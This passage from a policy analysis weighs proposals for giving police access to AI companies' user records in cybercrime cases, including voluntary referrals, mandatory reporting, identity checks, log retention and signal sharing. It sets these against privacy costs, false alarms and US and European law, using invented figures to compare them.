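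Referral may have more room to improve than any other step from offence to arrest. Using the hypothetical probabilities given earlier for each step, raising the referral rate from 1% to 30% would lead the police to thirty times as many AI-assisted offences.

That assumes the police act on the same share of referrals however many they receive. Suppose instead that they have the staff to act on 200 a year. They would then act on 20% of 1,000 referrals, or 4% of 5,000. The number of cases stays at 200, so extra referrals help only if they include better ones. Some might be better, because a referral that comes with a payment card and a home network address is easier to investigate than a victim's report with no suspect.

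American law may prevent AI companies from making some referrals to the police. But the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may tell the government more tightly than what they may tell others, and it allows them to give non-content records to private parties, including the victim of an attack. A provider could therefore send a hacked firm the IP address the attacker connected from, and the firm could pass it to the police.

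The proposal would work less well against attackers who use stolen accounts, because a referral might name the account's innocent owner. It would have no effect on attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

### Mandatory reporting

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a law requiring AI companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Van Dort proposes a version in which companies would send serious threats to a central tipline, where experts would decide which ones to pass on. Companies would not have to make the hardest decisions, and police would get fewer false alarms.

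The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a narrower duty, which requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is debatable. Most hacking would fall outside the duty because it doesn't threaten anyone's life or safety, and it falls outside the American emergency exception for the same reason.

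The closest working model is the system for reporting child abuse material. American companies that learn of such material must report it to NCMEC, the national clearing house, which forwards reports to police around the world. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. The law does not require companies to search for the material, but those that do find a great deal. OpenAI, for example, made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026.

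Many of these reports are useless. Germany's BKA judged only about half of those it received from NCMEC in 2024 to be relevant under criminal law. In Britain, the National Crime Agency says police arrest roughly 800 people a month over online child abuse, while NCMEC linked about 180,000 reports to the country in 2023. If each arrest had come from one of those reports, about one report in 19 would have led to an arrest. The true share is probably lower because some arrests begin with other leads, though a single arrest can also result from several reports.

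Even at that rate, mandatory reporting works far better for child abuse than anything now in place does for hacking. But an image of child abuse is itself illegal, so a report can be evidence of a crime as soon as it arrives. Asking an AI for a script that tests passwords is not in itself illegal, so investigators would first have to find out whether the user attacked anyone.

Banks face a similar problem, since most odd-looking payments are innocent. American banks must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect of involving crime, and they must not tell the customer. The law protects them from lawsuits over these reports. The reports can cover cyberattacks, and since 2016 the US Treasury has told banks to include network addresses and similar details in those cases.

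Its weakness is the volume of reports. The Treasury received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of European reports further. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that the median bank heard back from the police on 4% of its reports. Banks have an interest in showing that the reports are wasted effort, and the 4% figure leaves out cases in which detectives searched the database without contacting the bank. A report that nobody reads when it is filed can also identify a suspect years later.

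If a law made Anthropic report one in 100 of the 11.4 million accounts it closed in the first half of 2026, it would produce 114,000 reports in six months. Police would follow up about 4,600 of them at the rate the banks gave, far more than the few dozen government requests Anthropic receives. Whether this would lead to more arrests depends on whether police could pick out the right reports to follow up.

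More reports could even lead the police to fewer offenders. In the invented chain, companies refer 30% of identified offenders and the police act on 20% of referrals, so AI records lead the police to 0.32% of AI-assisted offenders. If a law raised the referral rate to 90% and the police still acted on 20%, that share would triple to 0.97%. But if the extra reports were so weak that the police acted on only 5% of all referrals, it would fall to 0.24%.

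A duty to report what a company knows can also discourage it from finding out. The law prevents this at banks by requiring them to monitor transactions, but a similar rule for AI companies would require them to scan everyone's chats. If an attacker used a stolen account, the reports would identify the account's owner instead. An attacker who ran a model on his own computer would generate no reports, and a tougher reporting law would give attackers another reason to run models that way.

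### Identity checks

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Anthropic has had limited checks of its own since 8 July 2026, asking some users of personal Claude accounts for photo identification and a selfie if it suspects abuse or that the user is under age.

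An identity check triggered by suspicion warns the user, who can abandon the account instead of uploading a passport. Police could easily find attackers who comply, but few careful attackers would. Anthropic also exempts business and API customers, so many attackers who run agents through the API would never face a check. Checking everyone at sign-up would avoid warning suspects, but it would mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of innocent people.

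Identity checks are meant to help link an account to a person. In the invented chain, investigators identify the user behind 30% of flagged accounts. Suppose half of the flagged accounts are the attackers' own, and investigators identify 50% of their users, while the other half are stolen or bought, and investigators identify 10%. If checks raised the share identified among attackers using their own accounts from 50% to 90%, the average would rise to 50%, and the final result from 0.32% to 0.54%. But if half of those attackers switched to bought accounts, the average would fall back to 30% and the final result to 0.32%.

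That switch is quite likely, because criminals already trade in AI accounts and some know how to get past identity checks. The checks might still raise the price of an account, which would deter amateurs more than gangs. Checks could also help a company recognise a banned user who comes back, as OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge killer. They wouldn't affect the use of open-weight models unless cloud firms also checked the customers who rent their computers.

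### Minimum log retention

Police often ask for records after a provider has deleted them. To prevent this, the Canadian government and police want to make some companies keep metadata, meaning data about communications. The first draft of Bill C-22 would have let the government require "core" providers to keep metadata for up to a year, but not the content of communications, web browsing history or social media activity (Fasken, *Bill C-22*, 2026). The House of Commons later cut the maximum to six months (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2*, 2026).

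According to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata*, a Senate committee then defeated a proposal to limit the rule to data that providers already collect. It is unclear whether the rule would cover AI companies, because the government would decide later which classes of provider count as core. The public safety minister could impose the same duties on other electronic services, but only with the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, a watchdog for such orders.

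For AI services, a six-month retention rule would matter most for API requests, which providers often delete within 30 days. If detectives' requests for data arrived evenly over the year after an attack, records would still exist for 8% of them under a 30-day limit and 49% under a six-month limit. The rule would help only with attackers whom the provider did not flag at the time, since providers can already keep flagged data for longer.

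Metadata alone would rarely prove what someone did with an AI model. It could show that an account connected from a certain address at the time of an attack, but not that the user asked an agent to break in. Police would still have to know which provider to ask, and OpenAI requires them to identify the account. Retaining metadata therefore gives police more time to follow leads they already have, but seldom gives them new ones.

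Requiring AI companies to keep metadata would work better against stolen accounts than identity checks do, because the metadata includes the network address of whoever used the account. An attacker who connects through someone else's home connection would still be hard to trace. A person who runs an open-weight model at home would leave no AI metadata to keep, but the rule might also cover firms that rent out computing power.

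### Sharing signals between companies

Attackers often use more than one AI service. The hacker in Mexico used Claude and ChatGPT, and the amateur in Addis Ababa used Claude Code and Codex. If one company bans such a user, the others may not know. Companies could share signals, such as email addresses, payment card fingerprints, server addresses or samples of malicious code, so that the others can search their own records.

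Technology companies already share information with each other to protect children. Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets members share signals about accounts that break their rules on child abuse. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with "industry peers" in compliance with the law, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. American law also makes it easier for companies to share data with each other than to report it to the police, at least when the data doesn't include the contents of communications.

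The main benefit of sharing information is that companies could combine partial evidence. Suppose an offender uses three services. Each has a 30% chance of flagging him and, if it then checks its records, a 30% chance of finding one that identifies him. If the companies don't share, each has a 9% chance of both flagging and identifying him, and the chance that at least one does so is about 25%. If they share, all three check their records when any one of them flags him. The chance of at least one flag is about 66%, and the chance that at least one company has an identifying record is also about 66%, so the chance of identifying him is about 43%.

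This estimate is generous, because an offender who uses the same false name everywhere leaves the same useless record three times. Sharing could expose a careless attacker who uses a stolen key at one company and his own card at another. Shared code and server addresses remain useful even if every account is stolen. They could also identify malware written with an open-weight model, if its author used a hosted service for something else. But unless a company refers the case to the police or the police ask for the records, sharing leads only to more bans.

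### Faster requests across borders

A detective who traces an attacker through several companies' records may wait weeks for each company to respond. The Deep Dive's *Why Bill C-22 Still Gives Police Warrantless Reach* describes an Ottawa case in which police waited between 12 days and 11 weeks for data on six social media accounts whose users they suspected of spreading sexual deepfakes.

Delays matter most when the police need each answer to know whom to ask next. Suppose they have to go through an AI company, an email company, a hosting firm and an internet provider in turn. If each of the first three takes 11 weeks, the request to the internet provider goes out after 231 days, by which time a provider that keeps connection records for six months will have deleted them. If each takes ten days, as under the EU regulation, the request goes out after 30 days. The police can't avoid this with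 a preservation request, because they don't know whom to send it to until the previous answer arrives.

Britain and Australia already have a faster route, through agreements with the United States that let their authorities send orders directly to American companies. OpenAI accepts requests under such agreements. Under Canada's Bill C-22, police could ask a court for permission to request data from foreign firms such as OpenAI, but officials said the bill would not compel those firms to answer.

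Of these proposals, faster requests depend least on how the attacker used AI. If he used a stolen account, quick answers make it more likely that investigators can trace his connections before the logs disappear. If he ran an open-weight model at home, there are no AI company records to request, but the police can still send the same orders to the firms that handled his email, servers and money. Speed does not help the police find a suspect's AI account, though, and a fast order achieves nothing in a country that ignores it.

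## What police access to AI records costs in privacy

Even a fast, lawful request for a suspect's chats can give police far more than his hacking commands, because people use the same chatbots for private matters. Proposals that go beyond such requests also expose people who have done nothing wrong.

### Why chats reveal so much

A chat often reveals more than a search log because it includes the person's reasons and several follow-up questions, not just what they looked up. A defence lawyers' representative told the Washington Post that there is "no guessing at what your thought process is". In the Post's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found chatbot logs cited in 12 American court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since police and litigants don't have to present everything they obtain.

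Some of these people had committed crimes. After a student in Missouri damaged 17 parked cars one night in August 2025, he asked ChatGPT whether there was "any way they could know it was me". He later let the police search his phone, pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. But a chat can also become public when its author is not accused of anything. A teenager sued four social media companies over his addiction and mental health, and the companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the court record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money.

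People also treat chatbots as advisers. Bradley Heppner, an American executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to prepare documents that set out his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 of them from his home, and in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that the company might pass data to the authorities. A Lawfare critique argues that law firms store confidential documents in the cloud without losing legal protection. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes a Michigan ruling from the same month that instead protected the AI materials of someone representing themselves in a civil case.

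Many of the transcripts came from people's own devices, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Limits on what AI companies may disclose would not have kept those conversations private.

Users regard their chats as private. In the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, which placed it above the contents of emails but below phone conversations. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that the government can subpoena chats. About a third of chatbot users had told a chatbot something they had kept from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits from such findings.

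### One criminal among 100,000 users

Police can get a warrant for one suspect's chats without anyone reading other people's. Finding suspects among all of a service's users is harder. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 12,000 are cybercriminals, and a filter catches 90% of the criminals while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. The share of flags that are right is

(12,000 × 0.9) / (12,000 × 0.9 + 1,199,988,000 × 0.001)

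The filter flags 10,800 criminals and about 1.2 million innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Flagging every criminal would raise that share only to 1%, because there are so many more innocent users. For half the flags to be right, the filter could flag no more than about nine of every million innocent users.

Human review helps a great deal if, for example, reviewers confirm 80% of the real criminals who are flagged but only 2% of the innocent people. The company could also use a narrower trigger, such as clear signs of a completed break-in or an extortion demand. That trigger might catch only 30% of criminals but wrongly flag one innocent person in 100,000.

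| Method | Criminals | Innocent people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 10,800 | 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| Broad filter, then human review | 8,640 | 24,000 | 26% |
| Narrow trigger | 3,600 | 12,000 | 23% |
| Narrow trigger, then human review | 2,880 | 240 | 92% |

The most accurate method misses three-quarters of the criminals, but reviewers would read the chats of only 12,000 innocent users, compared with 1.2 million under the broad filter. At five minutes per person, the broad filter's reviews would take about 60 reviewers a year. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff had reviewed millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's new checks for some business customers avoid this by hiding the content from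 its staff, who then cannot correct the software's mistakes by reading the chat.

These results depend on how common criminals are. If there were 120,000 of them, about 8% of the broad filter's flags would be right.

### Security researchers and other false alarms

False alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles crime, such as testers whom a bank pays to break into its network. If a million of the chatbot's users do legitimate security work and the broad filter flags 5% of them, that is 50,000 people, nearly five times the number of criminals it catches.

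Reviewers are likely to make the same mistake as the software. Suppose 3,000 of the 12,000 innocent people caught by the narrow trigger were security researchers, and reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of them and 2% of the rest. They would confirm 780 innocent people, 600 of them researchers, compared with 240 if the error rate were 2% for everyone. A list of systems that someone has permission to test, like the one Talos found in a genuine researcher's files, would help reviewers, but a researcher asking a quick question may never mention it.

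Researchers have already run into such obstacles. Claude's safeguards, for example, blocked some of OALABS's requests. A ban would deprive a researcher of a working tool, and a referral to the police could do far more harm. If police seized his computers, they might also take records of weaknesses that his clients had not yet fixed. Students, novelists and people trying to understand a virus on their own computer could also set off a filter. Van Dort notes OpenAI's concern about police visiting people who may have broken no law, and adds that a startled person's reaction could lead to serious harm.

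AI companies could let researchers register so that reviewers know who they are. But ReliaQuest found a forum seller offering accounts meant for vetted security staff, so reviewers should consider registration when judging a case but still check registered accounts.

### Self-censorship

Surveillance can also deter people whom no filter flags from asking sensitive questions. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Views of Wikipedia articles about terrorist groups and their methods then fell by nearly 30%, according to a study by Jon Penney that Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) summarises. Views of articles on topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive fell further.

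The size of the effect is uncertain. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the immediate drop was 20% excluding the article on Hamas, an outlier. Penney acknowledged that Wikipedia's traffic might have been falling generally, though a gradual decline would not easily explain a sudden drop. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that an earlier study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5%.

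Newer research on chatbots has found similar fears. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, one participant worried that a chatbot might be "hooked up to the government" to track transgender people. The study points out that people who use AI to avoid others' scrutiny, such as those who have not come out, also have the most to lose if their chats are exposed. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion. Both studies rely on participants' accounts of their fears, so they don't measure how many questions people avoided asking.

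Fear of surveillance could deter innocent people as well as criminals. Publicity aimed at offenders would also reach the three-quarters of Americans who don't yet know that the government can subpoena chats. If it led 1% of the service's 1.2 billion users to avoid a sensitive question, that would be 12 million people, or 1,000 for every cybercriminal on the service. The harm would be small for a student who skips a question about explosives, but it could be serious for a woman who doesn't ask about bleeding after an abortion.

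### Leaks and hostile governments

Storing records for longer gives thieves more to steal. If a provider had to keep its API records for six months instead of 30 days, a thief who copied them would get about six times as many. The activist who stole records of people's political opinions showed how revealing such records can be. Canada's retention proposal would reduce this danger by leaving out the content of communications, while universal identity checks would add passport scans to the records providers hold.

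Governments also seek out stored data, a pattern Stanford CIS (2025) sums up as "if you keep it, they will come". A government that wants a critic's chats can accuse him of hacking to get them. OpenAI says its American company may answer a foreign order that is valid in the issuing country, but only if disclosure is also consistent with American law, human rights norms and its own policies. The company's judgement is therefore an important safeguard, though it may be weak where a company depends on the government's goodwill.

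People change what they say when they expect punishment. After a new national security law took effect in Hong Kong, Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political topics, according to a study cited in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025). The paper's own mathematical model predicts that closer surveillance increases self-censorship even if punishments stay the same.

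### Do users keep a privacy right in their chats?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose this protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. In 2018, it refused to apply the doctrine to mobile networks' records of a phone's location.

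The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google provide data on phones near the scene. By six votes to three, the justices held that obtaining even two hours of someone's location data was a search. The majority compared the data to emails and documents, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. Saved AI chats fit that description well. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts are more likely to protect stored material if users treat it as their own or it reveals their personal activities. But the ruling concerned location data, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

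In December 2025, three of Pennsylvania's seven Supreme Court justices found no constitutional privacy right in Google searches, because people choose to type them and Google tells users that it collects data. Colorado's highest court had ruled the opposite way two years earlier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) notes that both courts relied on Google's terms of service and calls the question close. *Chatrie* weakens the argument that people choose to share their searches, since Google's users also had to switch on location tracking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), federal courts did not appear to have ruled on chatbot histories as of May 2026.

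Police may need a warrant anyway to read prompts and answers. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Stored Communications Act covers them, and notes that federal agents cited the Act when they sought a user's data from OpenAI. OpenAI requires a warrant for content, but xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Courts may give account and payment details much less protection, because the third-party doctrine still applies to bank records and phone numbers. These details are often the most useful data for identifying someone.

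Reverse searches are riskier for innocent people. In the child exploitation case, the agents wanted to know who had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Few people would ask that, but a search for everyone who requested a script to test passwords could return thousands of names. Google received its first geofence warrant, which seeks data on every device in an area, in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn writes that they came to make up over a quarter of the American warrants Google received. In July 2025, Google moved the location data to users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer these warrants.

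### Does a company ordered to search act for the state?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. An AI company that scans chats on its own initiative can usually give police what it finds without raising a constitutional problem, though other laws may limit what it discloses. If a law requires the company to scan, a court may treat it as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

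American child-protection law avoids this problem by not requiring companies to search for child abuse material. A duty to monitor everyone's chats for hacking would give defendants a reason to ask judges to exclude the evidence, so a law meant to help police could lead to fewer convictions. Banks already have to monitor transactions, but the Supreme Court sees no constitutional privacy right in ordinary bank records, whereas after *Chatrie* it may well see one in chats.

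### European limits on keeping data

European law restricts data storage itself. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep connection data for six months to two years. In 2016, it ruled that member states could not order the general and indiscriminate retention of such data, even to fight serious crime. In 2020, it allowed some exceptions, including the retention of all users' network addresses for a limited period to combat serious crime.

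These rulings concerned communications companies, but a European law requiring AI companies to keep all their users' metadata would probably face the same objections. A rule limited to network addresses would have a better chance of being upheld, and it would still preserve what is often the best lead when someone uses a stolen account. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for the purpose they collected it for, so an AI company cannot keep every chat indefinitely in case the police ask for it.

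Scanning could also spread beyond its original purpose. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) makes this argument about an EU proposal, nicknamed Chat Control, to detect illegal content in online communications. It describes a hypothetical care robot that at first comforts an old man and later reports his conversations and moods to relatives and health workers. The story is only an illustration, but the rapid growth in geofence warrants shows how quickly police can come to rely on a new source of data.

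### The case for access

Reverse searches can solve crimes when nothing else has. In the Pennsylvania case, police asked Google who had searched for a rape victim's name or address shortly before the attack. Someone had looked up her address twice a few hours before it, from an IP address in use at the home of a man named Kurtz. He had not been a suspect until then, and his DNA matched the evidence from the crime. If such searches had been banned, he might have remained free.

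Hackers also violate privacy, on a scale that few police forces could match. The South Korean group arrested in October 2026 stole 8.2 million records. If reading a few suspects' chats under a warrant prevented one such theft, it could protect the privacy of far more people than the search exposed. The digital rights group EFF argues that police should get a warrant for chats, as they must for letters, but it does not ask for an absolute bar on access.

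Keeping no records protects all users, including criminals. Proton VPN, a Swiss service that hides users' network addresses, received 47 legal orders in the first half of 2026, according to CyberInsider. It could not identify anyone because it keeps no connection logs. Some of those orders may have concerned serious crimes, so the strongest privacy safeguard can also harm victims.

### Ranking the proposals

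For a rough comparison using the invented figures, suppose the narrow trigger and reviewers correctly confirm 2,880 criminals and wrongly confirm 240 innocent people. As in the earlier example, investigators identify 30% of the criminals and police act on 20% of referrals. If the company refers only 1% of the criminals it identifies, police act against about two. If it refers 30%, they act against about 52. Assuming investigators can identify all the innocent people, who have no reason to hide, the company would also refer 72 of them at the 30% rate, and police would act against about 14.

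Now suppose a law requires companies to use the broad filter and report everyone whom reviewers confirm. They would report about 2,600 identifiable criminals and 24,000 innocent people. If police received so many reports that they could act on only 5%, they would pursue about 130 criminals and 1,200 innocent people. Reporting more people catches more criminals in this example, but police would investigate about nine innocent people for each criminal.

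Identity checks for everyone would affect many more people, though less severely. If the checks raised the share of criminals who can be identified from 30% to 50%, police using the narrow trigger would act against about 35 more criminals. The company would have collected documents from 1.2 billion people, or roughly 35 million for each extra criminal. That ratio would be higher if criminals switched to bought accounts.

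The table ranks the proposals by how much privacy people lose for each gain in detection, from least to most. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured the gains.

| Proposal | Who loses privacy | Likely gain | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster cross-border requests | People whom police already have legal grounds to investigate | Moderate, even with stolen accounts | A judge's approval for content |
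| Wider voluntary referral | Some flagged users, including researchers | Potentially large if police act | A narrow trigger and human review |
| Sharing signals between companies | Suspected users, across several services | Moderate, if a referral follows | Sharing only confirmed cases, with a right of appeal |
| Minimum log retention | Every user of the services covered | Small to moderate, for late requests | Network addresses only, for a short period |
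| Identity checks for everyone | Every user | Small if criminals buy accounts | Checks only on suspicion, and early deletion of documents |
| Mandatory scanning and reporting | Every user, above all those wrongly reported | Uncertain, and at risk in court | None that fixes the volume of false alarms |

A duty to report only confirmed break-ins, with no duty to search for them, would rank close to voluntary referral. Signal sharing ranks below referral because a mistake could lock a researcher out of several services at once. Mandatory scanning might catch more criminals than universal identity checks, but it ranks below them because being wrongly reported to the police harms a person more than uploading a passport does.

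Three safeguards would help with most of these proposals. Requiring warrants for content would let detectives start with account data and read private conversations only after persuading a judge that they have good reason. Notifying users of an order lets them challenge it. Notice can also warn a suspect, but a court can forbid it temporarily, and OpenAI's policy is to tell the user once the ban expires. Companies could also publish how many hacking referrals they made, how many led to charges and how many concerned innocent people, and use those results to narrow what triggers a referral.
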